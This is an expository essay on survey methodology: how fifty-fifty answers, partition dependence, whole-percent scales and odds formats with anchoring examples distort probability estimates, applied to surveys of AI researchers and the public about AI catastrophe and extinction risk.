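An analyst who treats every 50 as a real estimate overstates how many people think the odds are even. If the event is unlikely, this also raises the mean. Gouret argues that deleting all the 50s is also wrong if some of them carry information. In the HRS, 1,275 of the people who answered 50 did not say they were unsure, and deleting all the 50s would have discarded their views along with the guesses.

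#### Gouret's test

Gouret tried to identify uninformative answers without asking people about them. He used the same two-stage questions about a stock fund as in his work on gross rounding. If the threshold in the second question is below the lowest amount the person named in the first, the chance that the fund will be worth more than the threshold should be close to 100 percent. Even if we allow a 10 percent chance that the fund will be worth less than that lowest amount, an answer of 50 is at least 40 points too low, and Gouret calls it uninformative.

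Between July 1999 and March 2001, 1,231 people answered all the questions needed for the test, and 236 of them gave 50 for the first threshold. Of these, 150 (64 percent) failed the test. Gouret treats the 64 percent as a lower bound and notes that it is close to the 62 percent from the HRS follow-up.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the test can never show that a 50 is a real estimate. If the threshold is outside the range the person named, a 50 always fails. If it is inside the range, any chance from 0 to 100 is possible, so the test cannot classify the answer. The 64 percent therefore depends partly on how often the survey's procedure set a threshold outside the range.

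Gouret's published counts give some evidence that not all the 50s meant "I don't know". When the threshold was outside the range, 150 of 878 people (17 percent) answered 50. When it was inside, so that 50 could be a sensible answer, 86 of 353 (24 percent) did. If people with no idea were equally common in both groups, they would account for about 60 of the 86. The other 26 or so, about one in nine of all the 50s, would be people for whom 50 was a meaningful answer. This calculation is rough because the two groups may differ in how much they knew. Gouret also used stronger assumptions to classify the unclear answers. In a smaller sample from 1999, 11 of the 59 people who answered 50, about one in five, were then classified as possibly informative.

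People with no idea also gave numbers other than 50. Of the 240 answers that failed the test, 90 were not 50s, and more than half of those were other multiples of 10. A survey that asks only those who answered 50 whether they were unsure, as the HRS did, misses such people. In a survey about AI catastrophe, some respondents who have no idea may write 10.

To see how much the uninformative answers matter, Gouret estimated the return that each person expected and how risky they thought the fund was. Investors normally want a higher return for a higher risk, so the two should rise together. Among 247 people from 1999 whom the test could classify at least partly, perceived risk accounted for 11 percent of the variation in expected returns. Without the 50s that failed the test, it accounted for 43 percent, and without any of the answers that failed, more than 60 percent. Some of this improvement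 is built into the method, because a person who gives at most a 50 percent chance that $1,000 will grow gets an estimated return of zero or less, however risky they think the fund is. But the steep rise after removing the 50s suggests that they added a lot of noise.

#### Redistributing the excess

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, offer a middle way for answers that people have already given in an empty field. They developed two procedures, both of which have the same two stages:

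1. Estimate how many people would have answered 50 if they had received a printed numeric scale. The 50s above that number are the excess.
2. Move the excess to other values.

They tested both procedures on data from their own earlier studies, then applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution and bioremediation (the use of living organisms to clean up pollution). So they thought experts' answers might need the correction too.

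The method assumes, among other things, that the excess is visible in the data. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe the excess as the number of 50s beyond what would fit the overall shape of the other answers. This works if real beliefs form a smooth distribution around the middle. It fails if one camp thinks the event very unlikely and another sincerely thinks the odds are even, because the method would treat the second camp's answers as errors.

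Another assumption is how to redistribute the excess 50s. Comparisons of the two formats suggest that people who write 50 in an empty field to mean "fifty-fifty" would probably use any number from 0 to 100 on a printed scale. But the comparisons don't show how many would choose each number, and the distribution assumed can matter a great deal.

Suppose that 100 people answer a question about an unlikely event. Twenty answer 50 percent, and the other 80 answers average 10 percent. Judging by the rest of the distribution, we would expect only four 50s, so the excess is 16.

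| What the analyst does with the 50s | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 18 |
| Deletes them all | 10 |
| Moves the excess in proportion to the remaining answers | 12 |
| Spreads the excess evenly from 0 to 100 | 18 |

Spreading the excess 50s evenly from 0 to 100 does not change the mean, because the reassigned answers still average 50. Moving them in proportion to the other answers lowers the mean almost as much as deleting all the 50s, but it assumes that people with no idea would answer like everyone else if pressed. The survey cannot show which assumption is right, because these people never gave another number.

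Redistribution also works only for a group. It estimates that 16 of the 20 people did not mean 50 but cannot identify them, so an analyst cannot use it to find out, for example, whether people who have no idea about AI risk also favour slower development. To find that out, the survey would have to ask respondents whether they meant 50 or had no idea.

### When a question lists several outcomes

An answer of 50 percent splits the probability equally between an event happening and not happening. This suggests that people with no idea will also split it equally when a question lists more than two outcomes. The old principle of insufficient reason gives the same result. It assigns each of K outcomes a probability of 1/K when we know nothing about which will occur, so each of four outcomes would get 25 percent.

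Fox and Clemen show in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that the probabilities people give are systematically too close to an equal division among the outcomes a question lists. They suggest that people typically start with an *ignorance prior*, which gives every listed outcome the same probability, and then adjust it too little for what they know. This pattern is called *partition dependence* because the starting point depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

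For example, if we ask someone to divide 100 points between "rain" and "no rain" tomorrow, they will start from 50 for rain. If we list rain, snow, cloud and sunshine, they will start from 25. Someone who has seen the forecast will move away from these numbers, but if they don't move far enough, their answer for rain will be lower in the second case even though the weather is the same.

Other studies mostly support the finding. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence overall but found that it depended on context more than expected. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without expertise could give a lower and an upper probability, so someone with no idea could have answered "0 to 100", but their answers still depended on how many outcomes the question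 listed. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found that starting points influenced answers even in carefully designed questionnaires, and proposed correcting the answers afterwards with a statistical model.

#### The five-outcome question about AI

On the five-outcome question from AI Impacts, a respondent who has no idea can split the total equally by writing 20 percent on every line, which gives human extinction or something comparably bad a 20 percent chance. On the direct question, the same person would probably write 50 percent.

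The equal share also depends on how AI Impacts designed the form. If the form had listed "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes" separately, a respondent who divided the total equally among the six lines would have given each about 17 percent. The two worst outcomes would then have received 33 percent together, instead of 20.

A row of five 20s is easy to recognise, whereas a 50 on the direct question looks the same whether or not the respondent means it. Few people who had thought about the subject would divide the total exactly that way, so anyone with the individual answers could count such rows. The count would miss people who started from 20 and moved only part of the way towards their own view.

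The median answer for "extremely bad", the last line, was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. At least half the respondents therefore answered 5 or less, so at most half can have stayed at 20. That share must be below half if anyone gave another number above 5, such as 10 or 30.

A 2019 survey gives a tighter limit. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers who were asked the same kind of question gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2 percent and a mean of 7 percent. If a share *s* of them had answered 20 percent or more, their answers alone would have added at least 20 × *s* percentage points to the mean. Since the mean was 7, *s* was at most 35 percent, and it could be that high only if everyone else answered 0.

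The other lines are less reassuring. In 2019, the mean answers were 18 percent for "more or less neutral" and 16 percent for "on balance bad", both quite close to the 20 percent that an equal split across the five outcomes would give. In the 2016 survey, the medians for "extremely good" and "more or less neutral" were exactly 20. These may be careful judgements, but people who had started from equal shares and barely moved would have given the same numbers. Some respondents clearly did move, since 11 percent in 2019 put all 100 points on the two good outcomes.

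Grace and colleagues report that most respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and they take this as a sign of how open the future seems to researchers. That may be right, but partition dependence would also make people reluctant to give a listed outcome zero probability.

#### How far the equal share can pull an answer of 5

People who move most of the way from 20 may still end up too high. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a stated probability as a weighted combination of a person's support for an event and a prior belief about the listed outcomes. If the prior belief is the equal share, the formula for the five-outcome question is

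stated answer = (1 − *w*) × own belief + *w* × 20

where *w* is the weight on the equal share, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the person stays at 20). For someone who answered 5, we can work backwards to the belief.

| Weight on the equal share | Belief behind an answer of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent |
| 0.1 | 3.3 percent |
| 0.2 | 1.25 percent |
| 0.25 | 0 percent |

At least half the respondents answered 5 or less. For them, the weight cannot be more than 0.25, because a larger weight would put their own belief below zero. On the direct question, where the equal share is 50, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.1.

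If respondents typically gave the equal share a weight of 0.2, their answers would be about 6 points higher on the direct question than on the five-outcome question, because the equal share is 50 percent on the first and 20 percent on the second. In 2022 and 2023, the median was 5 percent on both. The comparison is not exact, because the direct question also covers disempowerment and because people's habit of answering 5 or 10 could hide a difference of a few points. But it gives no sign that the typical respondent was pulled strongly toward the equal share.

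A weak pull would still matter for someone who thinks the chance is very small. With a weight of 0.1, a respondent who believes the chance is one in a thousand would answer 2.1 percent on the five-outcome question, about twenty times what they believe.

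## Small chances on a percent scale

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand has to type 0.1 on a percent scale, and few people type decimals. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman gave 1,801 members of their Dutch panel an empty field, only two used a decimal on the opening question about cloudy weather (0.75 and 99.9), and hardly anyone did on the health questions that followed. Someone who sticks to whole numbers can only answer 0 or 1 for any chance below 1.5 percent, so chances of very different sizes get the same answer.

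| Chance | In percent | Nearest whole percent | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 5 | 400 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0 | 8,000 |

The table assumes that people round to the nearest whole number. Some will instead avoid 0 because it sounds like "never", and type 1 for anything they consider remote. This distorts an average more than rounding does. For a belief of 0.01 percent, typing 0 lowers the answer by a hundredth of a point, while typing 1 raises it by almost a full point, to a hundred times the actual belief.

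### Zero as "impossible" and zero as "very small"

An answer of 0 can come from someone who thinks AI could not possibly destroy humanity, or from someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, no evidence can change the first person's estimate, but evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by a thousand would raise the second person's to about 9 percent.

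In *Assessing small non-zero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) tried to separate answers of 0 that meant no chance from those that meant a very small chance. Their survey about H1N1 (swine) flu asked people for their chance of catching the disease, and of dying from it if they did, on a visual linear scale from 0 to 100 percent. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1 percent then got a follow-up question with more options in that range. The follow-up reduced the number of answers at 0 and spread out the answers below 1 percent.

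People who are offered a finer set of options may use it just because it is there, so the researchers checked whether the revised answers fitted better with people's attitudes to the disease and with what they reported doing about it. The revised answers did fit better. If people had picked among the extra options at random, the fit should have stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the original zeros covered real differences between small chances. A person who chooses 0 again when smaller numbers are on offer is more likely to mean "impossible".

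An answer of 1 has the same ambiguity, which the follow-up question can also resolve. Some people who write 1 mean a chance of about one in a hundred, while others want the smallest number above zero. The empty field in ESPAI doesn't separate these groups. It also records the same 0 for a researcher who rules out catastrophe and one who puts the risk at one in 10,000.

### Magnifying the range below 1 percent

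Another approach is to give small chances more room on the page. Bruine de Bruin and Carman credit Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues with a scale that does this, published in 2000. It is a line from 0 to 100 percent with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part from 0 to 1 percent. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so each equal step is a tenfold change, and one in 10,000 is as visible as one in 100.

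Woloshin's team tested the magnifier on 100 veterans and their family members and 107 university staff and students. Each person estimated the chances of six events on the magnifier and on three other scales: a plain line labelled with words, a plain line labelled with numbers, and a fill-in-the-blank "1 in x" form.

- *Ranking.* People also put the six events directly in order of likelihood. On the magnifier, the order implied by their estimates correlated 0.72 with the order they gave directly.
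- *Consistency.* About two weeks later, people answered again. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.55.
- *Ease of use.* Two percent of answers were missing or incorrect, and 65 percent of people found the scale easy.

The two plain lines did about as well on all of these, and the "1 in x" form did worse on every one. But the ranking test can't show whether the numbers are the right size. Someone who gives the six events 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent gets a perfect score if the order is right, even if the true chances run from one in a million to one in two. The retest correlation is also modest, with one set of answers accounting for only about 30 percent of the variation in the other.

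The magnifier made the smallest answers much smaller. When people were asked for the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets, the median answer was about one in 100 on a plain line and about one in 100,000 on the magnifier. Hardly anyone can believe that one parent in a hundred has sextuplets, so the plain line was too coarse to record what people believed. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested a change of wording on extinction questions for a similar reason.

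#### Does the magnifier pull answers down?

A magnifier scale gives so much space to tiny chances that it may also suggest tiny answers are expected. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) checked for this in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale for Assessing Risk* by asking about common events as well as rare ones. If the magnifier only improves resolution, it should lower answers about rare events and leave answers about common events unchanged.

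In their largest experiment, 463 undergraduates used either the magnifier or a standard scale, with or without figures for the actual risks. The magnifier lowered the answers for both rare and common events when the figures were missing, but the scale made no difference when they were given. A second experiment with 105 undergraduates again found lower answers for common events, and so did a survey of 222 patients with high blood pressure, who judged their own risk of heart attack and stroke.

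Woloshin's team had found no such effect for a common event, catching a cold in the next year. The studies may disagree because each of Woloshin's respondents answered on all four scales and could repeat a remembered number, while Gurmankin's undergraduates each saw only one scale.

A question about extinction is like the condition in which students received no figures, because there is no record of past cases to supply. *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability*, by Beuer-Krüssel and Krumpal, reports a related result for surveys about crime and other deviant behaviour, where people tend to overestimate rare risks. Asking in frequencies reduced this bias when the question gave the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general. A survey about AI catastrophe can ask in frequencies but has no base rate to give.

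#### A magnifier that opens after the answer

The swine flu survey avoided the suggestion problem by asking people to answer on a plain line and zooming in afterwards. The 2018 Dutch experiment used a similar design for one group. Wherever a person clicked on the line, a box opened to show half a percentage point on either side.

Compared with the empty field, this magnifier cut the share of exact zeros by 10 percentage points, but by only 4 points once the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers. So about 6 in every 100 answers moved from 0 to something above 0 but below half a percent. The plain line cut the share by 11 points before rounding and 9 after, so most of the people who left 0 there landed at half a percent or more. Some of them may have been aiming for 0 and missed, which the magnifier would have let them correct.

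Answers on the two versions fitted people's age, illnesses and health behaviour about equally well. In the one direct comparison where they differed significantly, the plain line did better. People also liked it slightly more (3.42 against 3.35 on a five-point scale), and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend it over the magnifier. But they asked about dying within ten years, heart disease and flu, which are common enough that a scale in whole percentage points is nearly adequate. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on chances of one in 10,000.

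For common events, survey answers can also be checked against statistics, which is a stricter test than ranking or retest. The average chance of survival that people report in the HRS, for example, is very close to the figure in official life tables. Nobody can make that comparison for human extinction. Researchers can only check whether a person ranks the risks sensibly, repeats the answer later, and holds attitudes that fit it, and a set of answers that is a hundred times too high can pass all three checks.

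### Why small chances come out too large

A scale of whole percentages doesn't by itself push answers only upward, since a chance of one in 1,000 can become 0% as easily as 1%. Yet people's estimates of rare risks are too high on average. Psychologists and economists have offered two main explanations. One is that people make random errors, which near zero have room to go only upward. The other is that people who doubt their own answer move it toward the middle of the scale.

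#### Random error above a floor

Someone who believes the chance is 1 percent, and whose answers vary from day to day, can err downward by at most one point but upward by as many as 99. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used random error to explain why people overstate small chances, and Costello and Watts (2012) developed the idea into a formula in *Surprisingly Rational*.

In their model, a person estimates the chance of an event by going through remembered cases and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each case with a small probability *d*. A misreading can turn "happened" into "didn't happen" or the reverse, and both mistakes are equally likely. Suppose the true share of cases with the event is *p*. The person correctly counts a fraction (1 − *d*) of these, and wrongly adds a fraction *d* of all the others:

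expected answer = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

For an event with *p* = 0.1 percent and an error rate of 5 percent, the expected answer is 0.9 × 0.1 + 5, or about 5.1 percent. In a thousand remembered cases, one contains the event. The person will nearly always count that one, but will also wrongly count about 50 of the other 999.

| True chance (percent) | Expected answer, *d* = 1 percent | Expected answer, *d* = 5 percent |
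|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (1 in a million) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 89.2 | 86.0 |

Above 50 percent, errors lower the expected answer, because there are more cases where the event can be missed than where it can be wrongly added. Near zero, the expected answer is almost equal to the error rate, whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, since those differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

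The bias depends on how the errors arise. In an earlier model, Costello assumed that estimates scatter evenly around the correct value. The average answer was then correct, so the model could not explain why people overstate small chances.

##### How strong the evidence is

Costello and Watts tested the formula on Irish weather, not on rare events. They asked students in Dublin related questions to check whether the answers fit together as the model requires. By the rules of probability, the chance that a random day is cold and windy, plus the chance that it is cold and not windy, minus the chance that it is cold, is zero. In the model each estimate has *d* added to it, so adding two estimates and subtracting one leaves an average of *d*.

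In the second experiment, 66 students gave estimates for nine pairs of weather events. Four sums of this type had similar averages, as the model predicts. Two longer sums averaged about twice as much, also as predicted, but they add no evidence because each is two of the four shorter sums added together. Students with a higher estimated *d* more often gave a combination such as "cold and windy" a higher chance than one of its parts (a correlation of 0.57), which fits the idea that both come from noise.

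Other sums have as many additions as subtractions, so *d* should cancel and the average should be zero. In an experiment with 83 people, one such sum averaged 0.66 points on the 100-point scale, which is very close. In the second experiment, that sum averaged −3.9 and another averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts emphasise the average of the two, −0.01, but it is close to zero partly because the two sums miss in opposite directions. Each is more than three standard errors from zero if all 594 values count as independent. This somewhat overstates the misses, because each student supplied nine values, so they are not quite independent.

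The weather is also an easy case for a model about memory, because a student in Dublin remembers thousands of days. Nobody remembers an extinction. With no true cases to count, the expected answer is *d*, and it isn't obvious what a person misreads. They might go through imagined futures or arguments instead of memories. Costello and Watts say that misread memories are only one possible source of noise and that they mean the model to show the effect of noise in general. The direction of the bias is therefore a reasonable guess for questions about AI, but its size is unknown, and the 5 percent error rate used above is only an illustration.

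#### Doubt about one's own answer

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, start from the observation that people often know that their answer may be wrong. They call this doubt *cognitive uncertainty*. It concerns a person's own thinking, such as whether they remembered and combined the evidence correctly, and differs from uncertainty about the world. In their model, a person answers with a compromise between the result of their thinking and a *default*, the answer they would give without thinking at all:

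expected answer = (1 − *w*) × own belief + *w* × default

The weight *w* grows with the noise in the person's thinking. The formula has the same form as the equal-share formula for the five-outcome question, but here the weight varies by person and question. If the default is 50 and the weight is 0.1, a belief of 0.1 percent becomes 0.09 + 5, again about 5.1 percent. At a weight of 1 the person answers 50, so the fifty blip is the extreme case of this pull toward the default.

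To measure the doubt, Enke and Graeber ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people in all. In one task, a computer picked one of two bags, each holding 100 red and blue balls, and showed participants one or more balls drawn from it. Participants knew the mix of colors in each bag and the odds of each bag being picked. They gave the percent chance that the computer had picked a particular bag, and a more accurate answer improved their chance of winning 10 dollars. They then said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. In more than 90 percent of cases they had at least some doubt.

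The task has a correct answer, so the economists could see how far each reply was from it. People with more doubt gave answers closer to 50, and this held at each step from the least doubtful quarter of answers to the most doubtful. Enke and Graeber also made the task harder, for example by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions. People then had more doubt, and their answers moved further toward 50. The second finding is stronger evidence because the experimenters changed the difficulty themselves, so they could rule out other differences between doubtful people and the rest as the explanation.

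They found the same pattern outside the laboratory tasks. A thousand people estimated the chance that 100 dollars in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a given amount after a year. The researchers chose the amounts so that the historical frequency of this outcome ranged from 1 to 99 percent. People who were less sure of their answers overestimated the chances of unlikely outcomes and underestimated the chances of likely ones. As a result, an unsure person can appear optimistic on one question and pessimistic on another without being either.

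The pull toward a default answer is weaker or harder to predict for small chances. Measured doubt was greatest for chances in the middle of the scale and smaller near the ends, so someone confident that an event is nearly impossible will shade the answer little. Enke and Graeber also do not claim to know what sets the default. They assume only that it lies somewhere in between, and allow that it may adapt to what seems sensible in context. An AI researcher who has read that colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may have 5 percent as a default. Doubt would then raise the answer of someone who believes 0.1 percent and lower that of someone who believes 30 percent, and the survey would understate how much researchers disagree.

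### Telling the two explanations apart on extinction

With a default of 50, the two formulas are the same straight line, with *w* equal to 2*d*. For example, an error rate of 5 percent and a weight of 0.1 give identical average answers at every level of belief. The weather tests can't distinguish the formulas either, because a fixed pull toward 50 adds the same amount to every estimate and cancels in the same sums. Those tests are evidence against shortcuts that distort different kinds of question by different amounts.

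Both explanations imply that people who put the risk of extinction at one in a million will answer, on average, almost the same as people who put it at one in a thousand. Both also imply that the answers to separate questions about possible causes will add up to too much. Suppose someone thinks each of five possible causes of extinction has a 0.1 percent chance. With an error rate of 5 percent, the five answers will average about 5.1 percent each and sum to about 25 percent, while the answer to a single question about all five together will average about 5.5 percent.

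The explanations differ on other points.

| Change to the survey | Random misreading | Shading toward a default |
|---|---|---|
| Ask also for the chance of no extinction | The two answers average 100 in total | The same, if the default is 50 |
| Ask the same people again later | Answers vary | Answers vary, most for those with most doubt |
| List more outcomes on the form | Little change | Lower answers, if the default is an equal share |
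| Make the question harder to think through | Higher answers only if people misread more | Higher answers |
| Compare people with equal beliefs but different doubt | Same answers, if they misread equally often | Higher answers from those with more doubt |

The most useful of these is a change in the default. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports that the beliefs people state shift with the default created by a question's design, even when that default carries no information. This happened in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official surveys of inflation expectations, including under payment schemes meant to reward honest answers. That supports shading, since misread cases should not depend on the form's layout.

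Zihlmann also proposes deliberately changing the default to recover the belief behind an answer. Enke and Graeber's formula shows why that can work. Suppose one random group has a default of 50 and averages 5.9 percent, and another has a default of 20 and averages 2.9 percent. The defaults differ by 30 points and the answers by 3, so the weight on the default is 0.1. Subtracting 5 points (0.1 × 50) from 5.9 and dividing by 0.9 gives a belief of 1 percent. The method requires knowing each group's actual default, which would be a guess on a question about extinction.

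ESPAI already contains a rough version of this experiment, because an equal share is 50 percent on its direct question and 20 percent on its five-outcome question. Shading toward equal shares with a weight of 0.1 would make answers to the direct question about three points higher, yet the medians were the same. Random misreading predicts a smaller gap. At an error rate of 5 percent, a researcher who believes the chance is 0.1 percent would answer about 5.1 percent on the direct question. On the five-outcome question, the researcher's five noisy estimates would add up to 115 percent, and scaling them down to 100 would put about 4.4 percent on the worst outcome. The equal medians therefore seem to fit misreading better than shading, although bunching at 5 percent could hide a three-point gap. Comparing each respondent's two answers would be a more sensitive test.

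The median was higher for loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general, which fits shading better than misreading. Misreading raises both answers by nearly the same amount, so the narrower event stays below the wider one. Shading can reverse the order if people find it harder to think about humans losing control of AI than about bad outcomes from AI in general, but ESPAI did not measure how hard they found either question.

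Simple noise also cannot produce the high answers. Suppose people who see no danger each have 20 cases in mind and an error rate of 5 percent. About 36 percent of them would misread no cases and answer 0, 38 percent would misread one and answer 5, and 19 percent would misread two and answer 10. Their median answer would be 5 percent, though none of them believes in the risk. But fewer than 0.3 percent would answer 25 percent or more, compared with 26 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey. Those answers must come from a real belief in a substantial risk, from much larger errors, or from people so unsure that they went most of the way to 50.

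## Whether "5 percent" stands for a far smaller chance

If misreading or doubt can lead people who believe a chance is one in a thousand to answer 5 percent, AI researchers' median answer of 5 percent may mean that they believe the chance is much smaller. People who suspect this usually cite one experiment, in which a new question format lowered the public's estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of several hundred thousand.

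The experiment grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks estimated the chances of global disasters, as did *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The two groups then tried to persuade each other. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

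### The public survey

The Institute, which studies forecasting methods, also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median estimates were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team suspected people who write a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. The team therefore surveyed the same people again with a different form.

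The new form gave ten examples of events with known chances, among them:

- a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

Respondents then estimated the chance of a given risk, such as human extinction by 2100, by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance."

| Risk by 2100 | Median, percent form | Median, odds form with examples | How many times lower |
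|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5 percent (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2 percent (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, however, with the median for AI at 40 percent of the median for all causes on the first form and 50 percent on the second. Respondents seem to have kept roughly the same view of how AI compares with other dangers while completely changing their view of how large the danger is.

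A median can fall this far without most people changing their answers much. Suppose that 49 of 100 people type 0 or 1 on the percent form because they think extinction is almost impossible, and the other 51 type 5 and mean it. The median is 5 percent. On the odds form, the 49 can write what they think, which is 1 in 100 million. If only two of the other 51 join them, the median becomes 1 in 100 million. The real answers were surely more spread out, but the example shows that we cannot tell from two medians how many of the people who typed 5 later gave a tiny chance.

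### Two changes at once

On the Institute's second form, respondents answered in odds instead of percentages and saw examples of rare events. Since nobody saw one change without the other, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Everyone also got the forms in the same order. Someone who gets the same question again below a list of rare events may conclude that their first answer was too high.

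Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One pointed to the examples, because of *anchoring*, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. Another expected the odds format to lower answers even with few examples. He argued that in daily life we hear odds for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for events with a chance of between about 5 and 95 percent, such as a party winning an election. To him, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are equal.

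One of them proposed a way to find out whether the rare examples or the odds format lowered people's answers. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning. Another would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5 or 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If answers dropped only in the first group, the examples would be responsible, and if they dropped only in the second, the format would be.

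The Institute has since run something close to one half of this test. It removed the rarest events from the list and asked the public again, and several respondents gave extinction the lowest chance still listed. The original medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, also fit this pattern, since they are slightly lower than the listed chance of a newborn becoming president. If that was the rarest event on the original list, the median respondent chose a chance just below the lowest one shown.

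So the examples taught people how to read small numbers, but they also gave some respondents the number they answered with. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was not sure how to interpret these answers. He said the respondents may be very bad at judging small chances, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

### From the public to AI researchers

The argument that AI researchers' answers are also far too high has several steps:

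1. The form of the question can move answers about extinction by almost six orders of magnitude.
2. AI researchers answer on the form that gave the high numbers, a percentage without examples.
3. On the other form, they would lower their answers much as the public did.
4. The lower answer is closer to what people believe.
5. So a researcher who types 5 believes in a chance far below 5 percent.

The experiment supports step 1 for the public, if "form" covers the examples, the odds and being asked a second time, all together. Step 2 is correct about the form, since ESPAI respondents type a percentage and see no rare events for comparison. But the public survey's question was about extinction by 2100, while ESPAI's questions also cover disempowerment and mostly set no time limit.

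Those differences can be large. In a later project, the Institute brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and one sceptical. The sceptics gave a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the worried group gave 25 percent. Both groups also considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included AI killing at least half of humanity and greatly reducing human wellbeing. The sceptics gave these 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. Such a sceptic could type 5 or even more on ESPAI's general question without exaggerating. The difference in time limits can't explain everything, because the median was also 5 percent when ESPAI asked about the next 100 years.

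#### Would experts move as far?

Nobody knows how much the odds form would change the answers of experts or superforecasters, because by September 2024 the Institute had not tried it on them. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups. The employee reasoned that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views on the risks, so the form of the question would influence them less. Superforecasters, the employee thought, should be more fluent in probabilistic reasoning than educated members of the public, so the switch to odds should confuse them less. The employee also said that the team had thought a lot about framing in general but not much about this effect, and that its size had surprised everyone.

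This is a reasonable guess, but it leaves open how much smaller the effect would be. Another reader pointed out in reply that the employee would still have been right even if answers fell by three orders of magnitude among superforecasters and four among experts. The superforecasters' median for AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 instead of 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' about 1 in 330,000 instead of 3 percent.

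The employee's reason for trusting the experts also applies less well to ESPAI. The tournament's experts had signed up for months of discussion about global risks, whereas ESPAI takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, only 10.3 percent of ESPAI respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the rest presumably had no firm view, so the form could more easily influence their answers. AI researchers work with numbers, which should help them with small ones, but they may still not write 0.01 when a survey asks for a percentage.

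### Which answer is closer to the belief

The answers given as odds may be what people really thought all along, but that is an assumption. A precedent for it is the question about sextuplets, where the far lower answers on the magnifier scale were plainly better.

Karger gave a smaller demonstration during the interview by asking his host for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, more than 14 times her first guess. Karger put the correct figure at around 1 in 50,000.

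But she could make that comparison because she knew enough about stings and lightning to judge which was more common and then adjust. Respondents have no similar knowledge about extinction from AI. A person can tell that it is less likely than a coin landing tails, but to say whether it is less likely than a newborn becoming president, they would already need the estimate they are being asked for. Someone who doesn't know will probably write a number near the "very unlikely" end of the list. Karger also acknowledged that it is hard to move from events with known frequencies to events without them.

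The odds form may therefore have pushed answers too low, as Gurmankin and colleagues suspected of the magnifier scale. The "1 in x" form also did worse than the other scales in the tests by Woloshin's team. The median answer for extinction from any cause between 2022 and 2100 was 1 in 15 million. If every 78-year period carried that chance, humanity would survive for more than a billion years on average, longer than animals have existed on Earth. It is hard to imagine that half of a group of college graduates thought this through and arrived at a figure that low or lower, though some people may believe it.

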